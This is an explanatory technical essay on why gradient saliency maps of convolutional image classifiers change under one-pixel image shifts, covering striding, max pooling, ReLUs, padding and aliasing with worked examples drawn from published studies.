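# Gradient saliency maps under small image shifts, and whether averaging over shifts corrects them

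## What is a gradient saliency map, and how should it respond when the image moves?

An image classifier takes a picture and gives each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "sheep", a numerical score. A saliency map is an image that shows how much each pixel matters to one of these scores. People use saliency maps to check what a classifier relies on. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a photograph of sheep in which a standard network also detected a cow, and they used a saliency map to trace the cow prediction to the black sheep. They made the map by hiding random parts of the image and recording how the output changed, which takes many runs of the network. A gradient saliency map instead shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It takes much less computation because one backward pass through the network yields all of these derivatives.

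In convolutional networks, a long-established type of image classifier, moving the image by a pixel or two can change the gradient map sharply even when the prediction hardly changes. One proposed correction computes the gradient on several shifted copies of the image, moves each gradient back to the original pixel positions and averages them. Whether this corrects the map depends on what a gradient measures and how we can reasonably expect it to change when the image moves.

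### From pixels to a class score

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers (red, green and blue) at each position. A convolutional network transforms this grid layer by layer. In a convolutional layer, a small array of weights called a kernel slides across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid called a feature map. The weights stay the same at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. A layer normally has many kernels, each producing its own feature map.

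A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the convolution. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function.

Many layers also shrink the grid. The stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step, and a stride of 2 halves the resolution. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes this as a form of subsampling, because moving the kernel in steps of two gives the same result as moving it in steps of one and discarding every other output. For an input i values wide, a kernel of width k, a stride of s and p zeros added on each side, the output width is (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. A 5-pixel row with a 3-pixel kernel, one zero on each side and a stride of 2 yields 3 outputs. The positions at which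 the layer reads its input form its sampling grid, which is fixed relative to the frame and does not move when the picture moves within the frame.

Pooling layers also shrink the grid, but they summarize each small window of values instead of applying learned weights. Average pooling outputs the window's mean, and max pooling outputs only its largest value.

The last layers combine what remains into one number per class, called the class score or logit and written f(x) for an image x. A softmax then turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. Gradient maps are normally computed from the score rather than the probability, because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

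### The input gradient

The input gradient is the list of partial derivatives of f with respect to each pixel value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make image-specific saliency maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. Near a given image x, a linear function also approximates a deep network, even though the network is far from linear overall. Changing each pixel i by a small amount d_i therefore changes the score by roughly the sum of g_i · d_i, where g_i is the derivative for pixel i. The pixels whose g_i is largest in magnitude need the smallest change to move the score by a given amount.

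Backpropagation computes these derivatives by working backward from the score to the pixels, with one rule for each type of layer. At a convolution, the gradient from above passes through the same kernel, flipped. At a ReLU, the gradient passes where the input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the four inputs to a ReLU are 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so only the 0.4 passes through. Average pooling divides the gradient equally over its window. Max pooling sends all of it to the position with the largest value, so the other positions receive none through that window, even if their values were almost as large.

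For example, a model might score a two-pixel image with f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels' brightness values. The gradient is (1, 10) at any brightness, so brightening the second pixel by one unit raises the score ten times as much as brightening the first. If x₁ = 200 and x₂ = 5, the first pixel contributes 200 of the total score of 250 and the second contributes 50. The saliency map still ranks the second pixel higher, because it measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel rather than how much each pixel contributes.

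*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. If one investment returns 1.05 times the stake and another returns 10 times, the derivative correctly identifies the second as the better place for the next dollar. But if an investor has put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. In the paper's terms, a plain gradient map is a *local* attribution, which measures sensitivity near the given input, while a *global* attribution measures a feature's effect relative to some baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the consequence in a regression test, where plain gradients gave each of three features with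 linear effects a relevance of about one, regardless of how much the feature had added to that particular prediction. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over randomly noised copies of the input, behaved the same way with less scatter.

### Signed, absolute and multiplied maps

The gradient is a list of positive and negative numbers, three per pixel in a colour image. It can be turned into a picture in more than one way, and the choice affects how the map looks and how it scores in tests.

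In a signed map, a positive value means that a higher pixel value raises the score. Simonyan and colleagues discarded the sign and took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels for each pixel. They also averaged ten maps per image, computed on cropped and mirrored versions, so their method already included some averaging over image position. Signs are often hard to interpret in photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball that is dark on a bright background in one picture and bright on a dark background in another. The sign flips between the two, although the ball is equally good evidence in both. They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while signed values can be informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black. Ancona and colleagues object that absolute values hide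 the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. In the two-pixel example this gives 200 and 50, which are exactly the pixels' contributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the products are guaranteed to add up in this way only for linear models. The multiplication also gives any pixel with value zero zero importance, whatever its derivative, so if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball. It can also carry a sharp edge from the photograph into the map where the gradient has none.

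Smilkov and colleagues also recommend capping extreme values, for instance at the 99th percentile, because a few very large derivatives can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

### What should happen when the image moves

A shift moves the whole image by a whole number of pixels. T_s denotes a shift by s, and T_s^-1 denotes the shift that moves the image back. In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, so T_s only reorders the pixels and T_s^-1 restores the original exactly. In an ordinary shift, as when a camera turns slightly or a program crops a photograph one column further along, pixels disappear on one side and new ones come in on the other. For an image 224 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift replaces one column, which is under half a percent of the picture, but a classifier may legitimately respond to the new column.

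A classifier f is invariant to shifts if its output stays the same when its input shifts, so that f(T_s x) = f(x). Textbook accounts, including Dumoulin and Visin's, credit pooling with providing this invariance for small shifts. A function that outputs an image is equivariant if its output shifts along with its input. For example, if a program outlines the cat in a photograph, the outline should move one pixel to the right when the cat does.

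Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that if a model is invariant to shifts, a faithful saliency map must be equivariant, meaning that it shifts with the input. They give the example of a heartbeat recording that wraps around at its ends. If the model detects the same abnormal beat before and after a shift, the highlighted stretch should move with the beat. They measure agreement as the cosine similarity between the map of the shifted input and the shifted map of the original (1 when the two maps are proportional, 0 when they are orthogonal), averaged over shifts. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, expect the same of maps for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, because vision models give roughly the same prediction after small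 spatial changes.

For the input gradient and cyclic shifts, exact invariance makes this a matter of proof. Suppose f(T_s x) = f(x) for every image x. Differentiate both sides with respect to the pixels of x. Because T_s only reorders pixels, the chain rule gives

T_s^-1 ∇f(T_s x) = ∇f(x),

where ∇f is the input gradient. In words: compute the gradient on the shifted image, move it back, and the original gradient reappears. The proof needs the two scores to agree for x *and for all images close to x*. Agreement at x alone is too weak, in the same way that two curves can cross at a point with very different slopes. Trained networks are only approximately invariant, and checking that the prediction survives a shift tests agreement at a single image. A map that fails to move with the picture therefore contradicts no theorem. It falls short of a standard that seems reasonable if the map is meant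 to show which parts of the picture matter.

### A different kind of shift

In the saliency literature, "shift" can also mean adding a constant to the pixel values without moving any pixels. The well-known study *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) uses the word in this sense.

They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits encoded from −1 to 0, keeping the weights identical and adjusting only the constants in the first layer to cancel the change in encoding. Both networks gave the same output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3 percent, so any difference between their saliency maps had to come from the saliency method.

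Plain gradients did not differ, as the algebra requires, although Molnar's summary of the study can leave the impression that they did. Gradient times input did differ, because the added constant enters the product. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one, changed when the reference was an all-zero image but not when it was a black image in the matching encoding. When Kindermans and colleagues added a faint drawing of a cat instead of a uniform constant, several methods displayed a cat as the explanation for a digit. The stability of plain gradients under a change of pixel encoding is unrelated to whether they are stable when the picture moves.

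### Two readings of misattribution

Misattribution covers two different faults. A map can assign importance to pixels that do not drive the prediction, or fail to assign it to pixels that do.

A saliency map does not always show the true gradient of the class score. Guided backpropagation, for example, changes that gradient because it alters the ReLU rule to suppress negative gradients during the backward pass. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which its maps looked much the same after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random ones.

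The derivative can also be correct but a poor guide to which features matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 1 the gradient method assigns x no importance, although x is the only input and accounts for the entire output. This is called saturation. If a network already detects a dog's ear with high confidence, small changes to the ear may barely change its score.

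Apart from rounding errors, a plain input gradient accurately measures the network's local sensitivity. If the gradient map changes when the image moves by one pixel, that sensitivity really did change, so any objection to the map has to be that local sensitivity is the wrong thing to look at. Averaging gradients therefore produces a different quantity rather than repairing a miscalculated derivative. To justify the average, one has to show that it tracks what the prediction depends on more closely than the single gradient does. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged the same difficulty with noisy-looking maps, where the scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides, or the raw gradient might be a poor proxy for importance.

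Sarpong and Commey distinguish a map's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to a person. A smoother map concentrated on the dog is more plausible, but it takes a separate test to tell whether it is more faithful.

### Tests of a saliency map

Researchers have no list of the important pixels to check a saliency map against, so they test maps indirectly. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two widely used tests. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant value, from most to least important according to the map, and tracks the probability of the class. A map scores well if the probability falls steeply early on, which makes the area under the curve small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a fast rise and a large area are good.

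A localization test measures how much of a map's importance falls on the labelled object. The simplest version, the pointing game, checks whether the map's highest value lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) joins several images into a grid and computes the share of positive importance that falls in the target class's cell. Only positive values count, so a signed map and an absolute map made from the same gradient can get different scores.

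## Why can a one-pixel shift change the gradient?

A gradient map moves exactly with the image if shifting never changes any image's class score, and a convolutional network can meet this condition. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows that the condition holds when every layer has a stride of 1 and the network ends by summing each feature map over all positions. Shifting the image then shifts the feature maps without changing their sums, apart from effects at the borders. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Its predictions did not change when the image shifted, and its accuracy of about 80 percent was close to that of a version with subsampling.

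Keeping every layer at full resolution takes too much computation for larger images, so practical networks shrink their grids with strides and pooling. Most also pad the borders with zeros. The sampling grid and the borders stay fixed when the picture shifts, so the network processes the same part of the picture differently. A small difference in the input to a ReLU unit can then switch the gradient through that unit on or off.

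### Stride

Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example with one convolution. The image is 16 by 16 pixels, all with the value 1. The kernel has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the stride is 2, and the score is the sum of the outputs.

The kernel is as wide as the stride, so each pixel lies in exactly one of the 64 windows, and its derivative is the kernel weight applied to it. That weight is −1 for the bottom-right pixel of each window and +1 for the other three. These values repeat across the image to form the checkerboard pattern, although only a quarter of the squares are "black".

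Now apply a cyclic shift of one pixel to the right. The windows stay where they were, so the new gradient has the same pattern in the same place in the frame. Moving it back by one pixel to line it up with the original picture puts the −1s in the neighbouring columns:

```
 original position       shifted, then moved back

  1   1   1   1            1   1   1   1
  1  -1   1  -1           -1   1  -1   1
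  1   1   1   1            1   1   1   1
  1  -1   1  -1           -1   1  -1   1
```

The gradient has changed sign at every pixel in every second row, which is half of the image. The score is still 128, because a cyclic shift does not change a uniform image.

Both gradients are exact. Adding 0.1 to a pixel with derivative −1 lowers the score from 128 to 127.9, but adding 0.1 to the same point of the picture after the shift raises the score from 128 to 128.1. The scores before and after the shift are equal for the uniform image but are no longer equal once one pixel differs from the rest, so the chain-rule argument does not apply.

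With a stride of 1 and wrapped borders, the filter would apply all four weights to every pixel. Every derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the gradient would have no pattern that could stay in place when the image shifts.

An absolute-value map would hide the problem in this example, because all the derivatives have size 1, but not when the weights differ in size or the windows overlap unevenly. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes uneven overlap in networks that generate images. These networks often enlarge a small grid with a transposed convolution, in which each value contributes to a patch of the larger grid. If the patch width is not a multiple of the spacing between patches, some positions receive more contributions than others. The backward pass of an ordinary convolution is a transposed convolution, so the same unevenness appears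 in gradients.

The common case is a kernel three pixels wide with a stride of 2. Along a row, every second pixel lies in two windows and the others lie in one. If all the weights are 1, the derivatives alternate between 1 and 2. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others. Odena and colleagues remark that a network then depends much more on some pixels than on others "for no good reason". Training could in principle find weights that balance the overlap, but Odena and colleagues report that this is difficult in practice, and that training often produces similar patterns even when the kernels overlap evenly. Herdt and colleagues' kernel shows that such a pattern can arise even with perfectly even overlap.

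The extreme case is a kernel one pixel wide with a stride of 2. It reads only one position in four, so the other three get no gradient through that layer. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that ResNet34 and ResNet50, two widely used image classifiers, contain such layers. A ResNet consists of blocks in which a shortcut carries the input past a few convolutions and adds it to their output. In the version of ResNet50 supplied with Keras, a deep-learning library, both the shortcut and the main branch begin with a one-pixel kernel of stride 2 wherever the grid shrinks between stages, so the network ignores three quarters of the feature map it has computed at those points. Convolutions closer to the image spread the remaining gradient to neighbouring positions, so the gradient at the pixels does not have such clean gaps.

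*Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) notes that training uses the same backward pass as the saliency maps, so the checkerboard pattern also affects the kernels a network learns.

### Max pooling

Unlike the checkerboard in the stride example, the pattern that max pooling adds depends on the image, because each window passes the gradient only to its largest value.

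Max pooling the row (3, 2.9, 0.1, 0) in windows of two gives 3 and 0.1. If the score is their sum, 3.1, its gradient with respect to the row is (1, 0, 1, 0). The derivative for 2.9 is 0 because its window also contains 3, while the derivative for the much smaller 0.1 is 1 because the other value in its window is 0.

A cyclic shift by one position turns the row into (0, 3, 2.9, 0.1). The first window now holds 0 and 3, and the second holds 2.9 and 0.1. Their maxima are 3 and 2.9, so the score rises to 5.9. The gradient is (0, 1, 1, 0), which becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) when shifted back to the original positions. The derivative for 2.9 has gone from 0 to 1, and the derivative for 0.1 has gone from 1 to 0.

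The gradient is again correct in both positions. In the first position, raising 2.9 to 2.95 leaves the score at 3.1 because 3 is still the larger value. In the second position, the same change raises the score from 5.9 to 5.95.

The score nearly doubles in this example, but the gradient can change by the same amount when the score barely changes. With the values (3, 2.9, 2.8, 0), the score is 3 + 2.8 = 5.8 before the shift and 3 + 2.9 = 5.9 after it. The gradient still changes from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0).

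*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) explains the effect by splitting max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of each window at stride 1, and the second keeps every other maximum. The maxima shift with the image, but the second step always keeps the same positions, so a one-pixel shift changes which maxima it keeps. For the row (3, 2.9, 0.1, 0), with the last window wrapping around to the start, the first step gives 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 3. Pooling the original row keeps the first and third of these, which add up to 3.1. After a one-pixel shift, it keeps the second and fourth, which add up to 5.9. Zhang's own example is the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), which pools to (0, 1, 0, 1) in its original position and to (1, 1, 1, 1) after a one-pixel shift.

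Average pooling is less sensitive to shifts because it divides the gradient equally within each window. In the four-value example, every derivative would be one half in both positions. But the windows still lie on a fixed grid, so a shift can change the output. Averaging Zhang's row in pairs gives (0, 1, 0, 1) in one position and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the other. Both sum to 2, but any later layer that treats a 1 differently from two halves will produce different results.

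Three-by-three max-pooling windows overlap at a stride of 2, so one large value can be the maximum in up to four windows and receive the gradient from all of them. The positions of these maxima depend on the image, so the resulting pattern looks less regular than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues saw both patterns in images made by following a network's gradients, and they attribute the less regular one to max pooling.

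### ReLU units

A ReLU acts on each position separately, so if its input shifts with the image, its output shifts the same way. But an earlier strided layer can change the values that reach the ReLU when the image shifts. The ReLU passes the gradient unchanged where its input is positive and blocks it elsewhere, so even a modest change in value can block the gradient at a position or let it through.

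Azulay and Weiss give an example in which a single bright pixel moves one place to the left in a row of seven. They blur the row with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and then keep every other value. This leaves (0, 4, 4, 0) in the first position and (1, 6, 1, 0) in the second. Both rows add up to 8, so the total does not yet depend on the pixel's position. They then subtract 5 and apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In the first position no value exceeds 5, so every unit is off, but in the second the unit with the value 6 stays on.

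The shift changes the gradient of the summed output from zero at every pixel to (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0), a broad bump around the bright pixel. A gradient map would mark no pixel as important before the shift and would highlight the bright spot after it.

A network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches on or off and no pooling window selects a different input, the score is a linear function of the pixels and the gradient is constant. When a ReLU switches, the score stays continuous but its gradient jumps. A one-pixel shift changes most pixel values in a detailed photograph, so many ReLUs may switch. The effects can largely cancel in the score, which sums contributions from all pixels, but not in a saliency map, which shows each pixel's derivative separately.

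### Padding and borders

The zeros that pad each feature map stay still when the picture moves, and they make edge pixels count less. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a three-by-three kernel covers an interior pixel in nine of its positions but a corner pixel in only four. With all weights equal to 1, an interior pixel has a derivative of 9, an edge pixel 6 and a corner pixel 4, even at a stride of 1. When a point moves from the outermost column into the next one, its derivative rises from 6 to 9.

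Strides can make the padding uneven. For an image 224 pixels wide, a three-pixel kernel with one zero of padding on each side and a stride of 2, the output width is 111.5, rounded down, plus 1. Because of the rounding, the last window stops before the zero on the right, so the kernel covers only the zero on the left. Alsallakh and colleagues found that 224-pixel images, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, cause this imbalance at all five downsampling layers of a ResNet. With 225 pixels, the padding is even at every layer. When they retrained ResNet50 at this size, without adding any picture content, its accuracy rose from 75.65 to 76.01 percent, and the kernels around the downsampling layers became more symmetric.

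The study began with a traffic light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, after the scene had moved slightly up or down. The padding had produced lines in the feature maps, and a clearly visible light scored only 7 percent in the band of the image that these lines affected. Moving the same scene up or down brought the score back up.

Border effects can also reach far inward. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed small photographs in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square and trained networks to tell the two positions apart. A network that treats all positions alike could only guess. They then added wider and wider black borders around the square to find the distance at which the networks could no longer do the task. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, still succeeded 128 pixels from the edge.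 No pixel of a 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the borders can in principle influence the result anywhere in it. However, the two positions were 56 pixels apart in each direction, so the experiment does not measure how much the borders contribute when an object in the middle moves by one pixel.

### How strides multiply

Each layer with a stride of 2 doubles the spacing, measured in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in the feature map. Neighbours are two pixels apart after one such layer, 16 after four and 32 after five.

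The gradient pattern grows in the same way. Take a row of pixels far from any border, three-pixel kernels with all weights equal to 1, and a score that adds up the final outputs. The derivatives then repeat as follows:

| Layers with stride 2 | Repeating pattern of derivatives | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 pixels |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2, 3 | 4 pixels |
| 3 | 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4 | 8 pixels |

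With three layers, the largest derivative in a row of pixels is five times the smallest. In two dimensions the ratio is 25. A one-pixel shift can change the derivative at a point from 1 to 4, while an eight-pixel shift leaves it unchanged. Alsallakh and colleagues made maps of this kind for whole networks by setting every weight to 1 and counting the paths from each pixel to the last convolutional layer. The maps for ResNets, whose downsampling kernels are wider than their stride, had a checkerboard pattern. So did the map for VGG-19, an older network of plain convolutions and max pooling, after they widened its pooling windows from two pixels to three.

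The period depends only on the strides, so it also holds for real weights, which are not all 1. Zhang tested this on a VGG network with five max pooling layers, using cyclic shifts and wrapped borders so that padding would not affect the result. Every feature map before the first subsampling step moved exactly with the image. After that step, only shifts by multiples of 2 pixels gave an exact match, and each further subsampling step doubled that number.

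If a network has a total stride of 32, wrapped borders and a final average over all positions, shifting the image by any multiple of 32 pixels leaves its score exactly the same. Because this holds for every image, the chain rule implies that the gradient moves exactly with the image. Other shifts have no such guarantee, and only one in 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift is a multiple of 32 in both directions. Azulay and Weiss give a total stride of 60 for the ImageNet classifier InceptionResNetV2, which reduces this to one in 3,600. A one-pixel shift is among the worst because it changes the image's position relative to every downsampled grid in the network, while a 16-pixel shift changes it only relative to the coarsest.

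### Aliasing

In signal processing, aliasing is the error that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail it samples. Under the definition used in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021), it makes the high-frequency components of a signal indistinguishable from its low-frequency ones. Zhang mentions the familiar case of a wheel that seems to spin backwards in a film because the camera takes too few frames per second.

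"Frequency" in an image means how quickly the brightness varies from place to place. The sampling theorem of Shannon and Nyquist requires a grid to take at least two samples for each cycle of the finest variation. The row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has one cycle every two pixels, so a layer with a stride of 2 takes only one sample per cycle and gets either 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0. The stripes become a uniform bright or dark area, and a one-pixel shift switches it from one to the other. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) makes the same point about strided layers in general. The even-numbered and odd-numbered samples are equally valid summaries of a signal, but standard networks always keep the even ones, so an image and its one-pixel shift yield different summaries.

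A similar effect occurs in the backward pass. Backpropagation through a subsampling step puts each gradient value at the position it came from and fills the skipped positions with zeros. A constant gradient of 1, 1, 1 on the coarse grid becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 on the fine grid. This is the sum of a constant ½ and an alternation between +½ and −½, the fastest variation the fine grid can represent. Each subsampling step can therefore add high-frequency content that was absent from the incoming gradient.

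The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. Zhang builds this into the network by placing a small blur between the two steps of max pooling. In the eight-value example, the two outputs become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer together than before. Ribeiro and Schön found that an image classifier could in principle learn such blurs itself, but that training did not lead it to prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers.

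The row in the ReLU example was blurred before sampling, so blurring alone does not solve the problem. The sharp corner in a ReLU creates new detail that may be too fine for the grid on which the ReLU operates. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists ReLUs, subsampling and max pooling as sources of aliasing, and states that convolutions with a stride of 1 do not cause it. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, argue that earlier designs could not guarantee invariance because they removed only part of the aliasing. Their design also replaces the usual activation functions with polynomials, whose effect on the frequencies has a known limit.

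### Where the high frequencies enter a real network

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024, first released in 2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues traced high-frequency content through whole classifiers, layer by layer. They did this to motivate a filter that removes such content from saliency maps, but their analysis also tests the account above on networks with realistic weights.

They compute the gradient of the class score at a given layer and take its Fourier transform, which splits the gradient map into waves of different fineness. They then average the strength of the waves at each level of fineness across all directions. They call the resulting curve, which runs from coarse to fine, the Fourier signature. They fit a straight line to this curve and record its slope. A steep downward slope means that the gradient contains little fine detail, while a slope near zero means that fine variation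 is almost as strong as coarse variation.

In ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the gradient showed no strong high-frequency pattern in the last stage of the network, where the backward pass begins. A checkerboard appeared after the first downsampling step on the way back to the image. The slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step and stayed fairly stable between steps. An untrained network with random weights followed a similar course, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. Substituting average pooling made the slopes clearly steeper and the checkerboard weaker.

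Muzellec and colleagues attribute the jumps mainly to max pooling. The layers of ResNet50V2 make this attribution doubtful for most of them. In the Keras version of the network, the grid shrinks at five points:

| Place in the network | What halves the grid | Spacing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 2 pixels |
| Second layer | 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 4 pixels |
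| End of stage conv2 | 3×3 convolution, stride 2; on the shortcut, max pooling with a window of 1 and stride 2 | 8 pixels |
| End of stage conv3 | the same pair | 16 pixels |
| End of stage conv4 | the same pair | 32 pixels |

Only the second layer is max pooling in the usual sense. The later layers, which the newer Keras 3 retains, are also called max pooling in the code, but each takes the maximum of a single value, so they only keep one position in four. The convolution beside them also has a stride of 2. If Muzellec and colleagues used this standard version, the jumps between the later stages come from striding. Their substitution can't separate the effects of striding from those of max pooling either, because they replaced both the strided convolutions and the max pooling in the average pooling variant.

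VGG16 offers a cleaner comparison because it has no strided convolutions and its five max pooling layers use two-by-two windows. The gradient's high-frequency content also rose at each pooling layer in both trained and untrained versions of this network. In the trained network it then fell within each stage, so the convolutions partly smoothed the gradient again. Replacing max pooling with average pooling removed the visible checkerboard and lowered the high-frequency content below that of the convolutional layers. If the new layers kept the same windows, the grid was the same in both versions, and the difference must come from how the gradient is distributed within each window. The results from the two networks suggest that both striding and max pooling's selection of a single input per window contribute to the high-frequency content.

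The positions of the jumps are more informative than their sizes. Muzellec and colleagues caution that slopes from different stages are not comparable, because the grids differ in size and the curves in length. This problem does not affect comparisons between two versions of a network at the same layer, which provide the evidence against max pooling in VGG16.

The amount of the pattern that reaches the input pixels seems to vary. In a ResNet34, Herdt and colleagues found a strong checkerboard in saliency maps of the hidden layers, but the maps at the input looked smooth. They made these maps with DeepLift, a method related to the gradient that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. A high-frequency map could also be stable, since fine detail could in principle move with the image. Muzellec and colleagues measured each gradient with the image in a single position,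 so their analysis identifies the source of the fine pattern but doesn't show how much the map changes when the image moves.

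## How unstable are the maps in trained networks?

The examples so far used a single layer or a short row of numbers. A whole trained network combines thousands of such effects, which could reinforce one another or cancel. An exactly invariant network is a benchmark because its gradient has to move with the image. The predictions of trained networks are usually nearly invariant, but this is weak evidence that their gradients move with the image.

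### Why near-invariance is not enough

The chain-rule argument for cyclic shifts extends to any transformation that multiplies the image by an invertible matrix, as Crabbé and van der Schaar prove. If the transformation leaves the model's output unchanged, the gradient at the transformed image is the original gradient multiplied by the inverse of the matrix's transpose. For a cyclic shift, this means the gradient moves with the image, but other transformations may change it differently. For example, if a model ignored overall brightness, so that f(2x) = f(x), the gradient would halve when the brightness doubled.

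Suppose the scores before and after a cyclic shift are only nearly equal, and call their difference h(x) = f(T_s x) − f(x). The gradient of h is T_s^-1 ∇f(T_s x) − ∇f(x), which is the moved-back map minus the original map. The maps nearly match only if this gradient is small, and a function can stay very close to zero and still have a large gradient.

For example, let x be the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 1. Suppose the score is x before a shift and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) after it. The two scores never differ by more than 0.01, but the derivative changes from 1 to 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. Depending on x, the shift could make the pixel look eleven times as important or reverse the sign of its derivative. The ripple repeats every 0.0063 units of brightness, which is less than two grey levels in a 256-level image.

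Near-invariance over all images limits the average mismatch between two gradient maps across a range of pixel values, but the mismatch at a single image can still be large. If h always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, it can change by at most 0.02 between any two images. Its average slope over a brightness range of 0.1 is therefore at most 0.2 in size, even though its slope at single points reaches 10.

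### Maps of exactly invariant models

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured map stability with their cosine score, which compares the map of the shifted input with the shifted map of the original. In the earlier example with a two-by-two kernel and a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift reversed the sign of half the derivatives, which gives a cosine of 0. With absolute values, the cosine would be 1. In the max pooling example, where (1, 0, 1, 0) became (1, 1, 0, 0), the cosine is 0.5. A uniform grey map scores 1 under every cyclic shift, so a high score does not show that a map is informative. Crabbé and van der Schaar present the score as one check among several.

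They first tested two classifiers that were exactly invariant to shifts by design. One labelled electrocardiogram recordings, each a heartbeat of 187 time steps, as normal or abnormal. The other sorted 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST into ten classes. Both classifiers, called All-CNNs, had three convolutions with a stride of 1 and wrapped borders, followed by an average over all positions and three fully connected layers.

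They scored 1,000 heartbeats under every cyclic shift. They gave the clothing pictures a black border ten pixels wide so that shifting wouldn't push any part of the garment out of the frame, then scored 500 of them under 100 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift.

Some methods failed even on these models. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference is guaranteed to be equivariant for them, because shifting the reference doesn't change it. Gradient Shap, a related method that uses random reference points, has no such guarantee. In five failure cases on FashionMNIST, the cosine between its maps was only 0.06 to 0.21, although the prediction hardly changed. These values are weak evidence about the network's gradients, since random references can produce different maps even when the image stays still.

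### Maps of nearly invariant models

Crabbé and van der Schaar then replaced the average over positions with a flattened layer, which has a separate weight for every position in the last feature map. They trained one version on randomly shifted data and another on unshifted data. The version trained on shifted data made almost invariant predictions, but its maps agreed significantly less well than those of the exactly invariant model. These maps came from integrated gradients and other attribution methods, not the plain gradient.

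The cause of the drop is uncertain because the flattened heartbeat network also had three max pooling layers that the original lacked. These layers shortened the recording from 187 positions to 23, so the sampling grid could have contributed to the drop. It is unclear whether the flattened clothing network used pooling. Its published description lists the same pooling layers but gives the flattened layer 294,912 inputs, which equals 128 feature maps at the bordered picture's full size of 48 by 48. Three rounds of pooling would have left only 4,608 inputs.

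Their experiment on the plain gradient used rotations and reflections instead of shifts. They trained wide residual networks, a variant of ResNets, whose design strongly favours but does not enforce the same output for rotated and mirrored images. They tested only transformations that reorder pixels, such as quarter turns and mirror images, so an exactly invariant network would again have to give matching gradients. During training the predictions remained almost invariant, but the gradients stopped matching.

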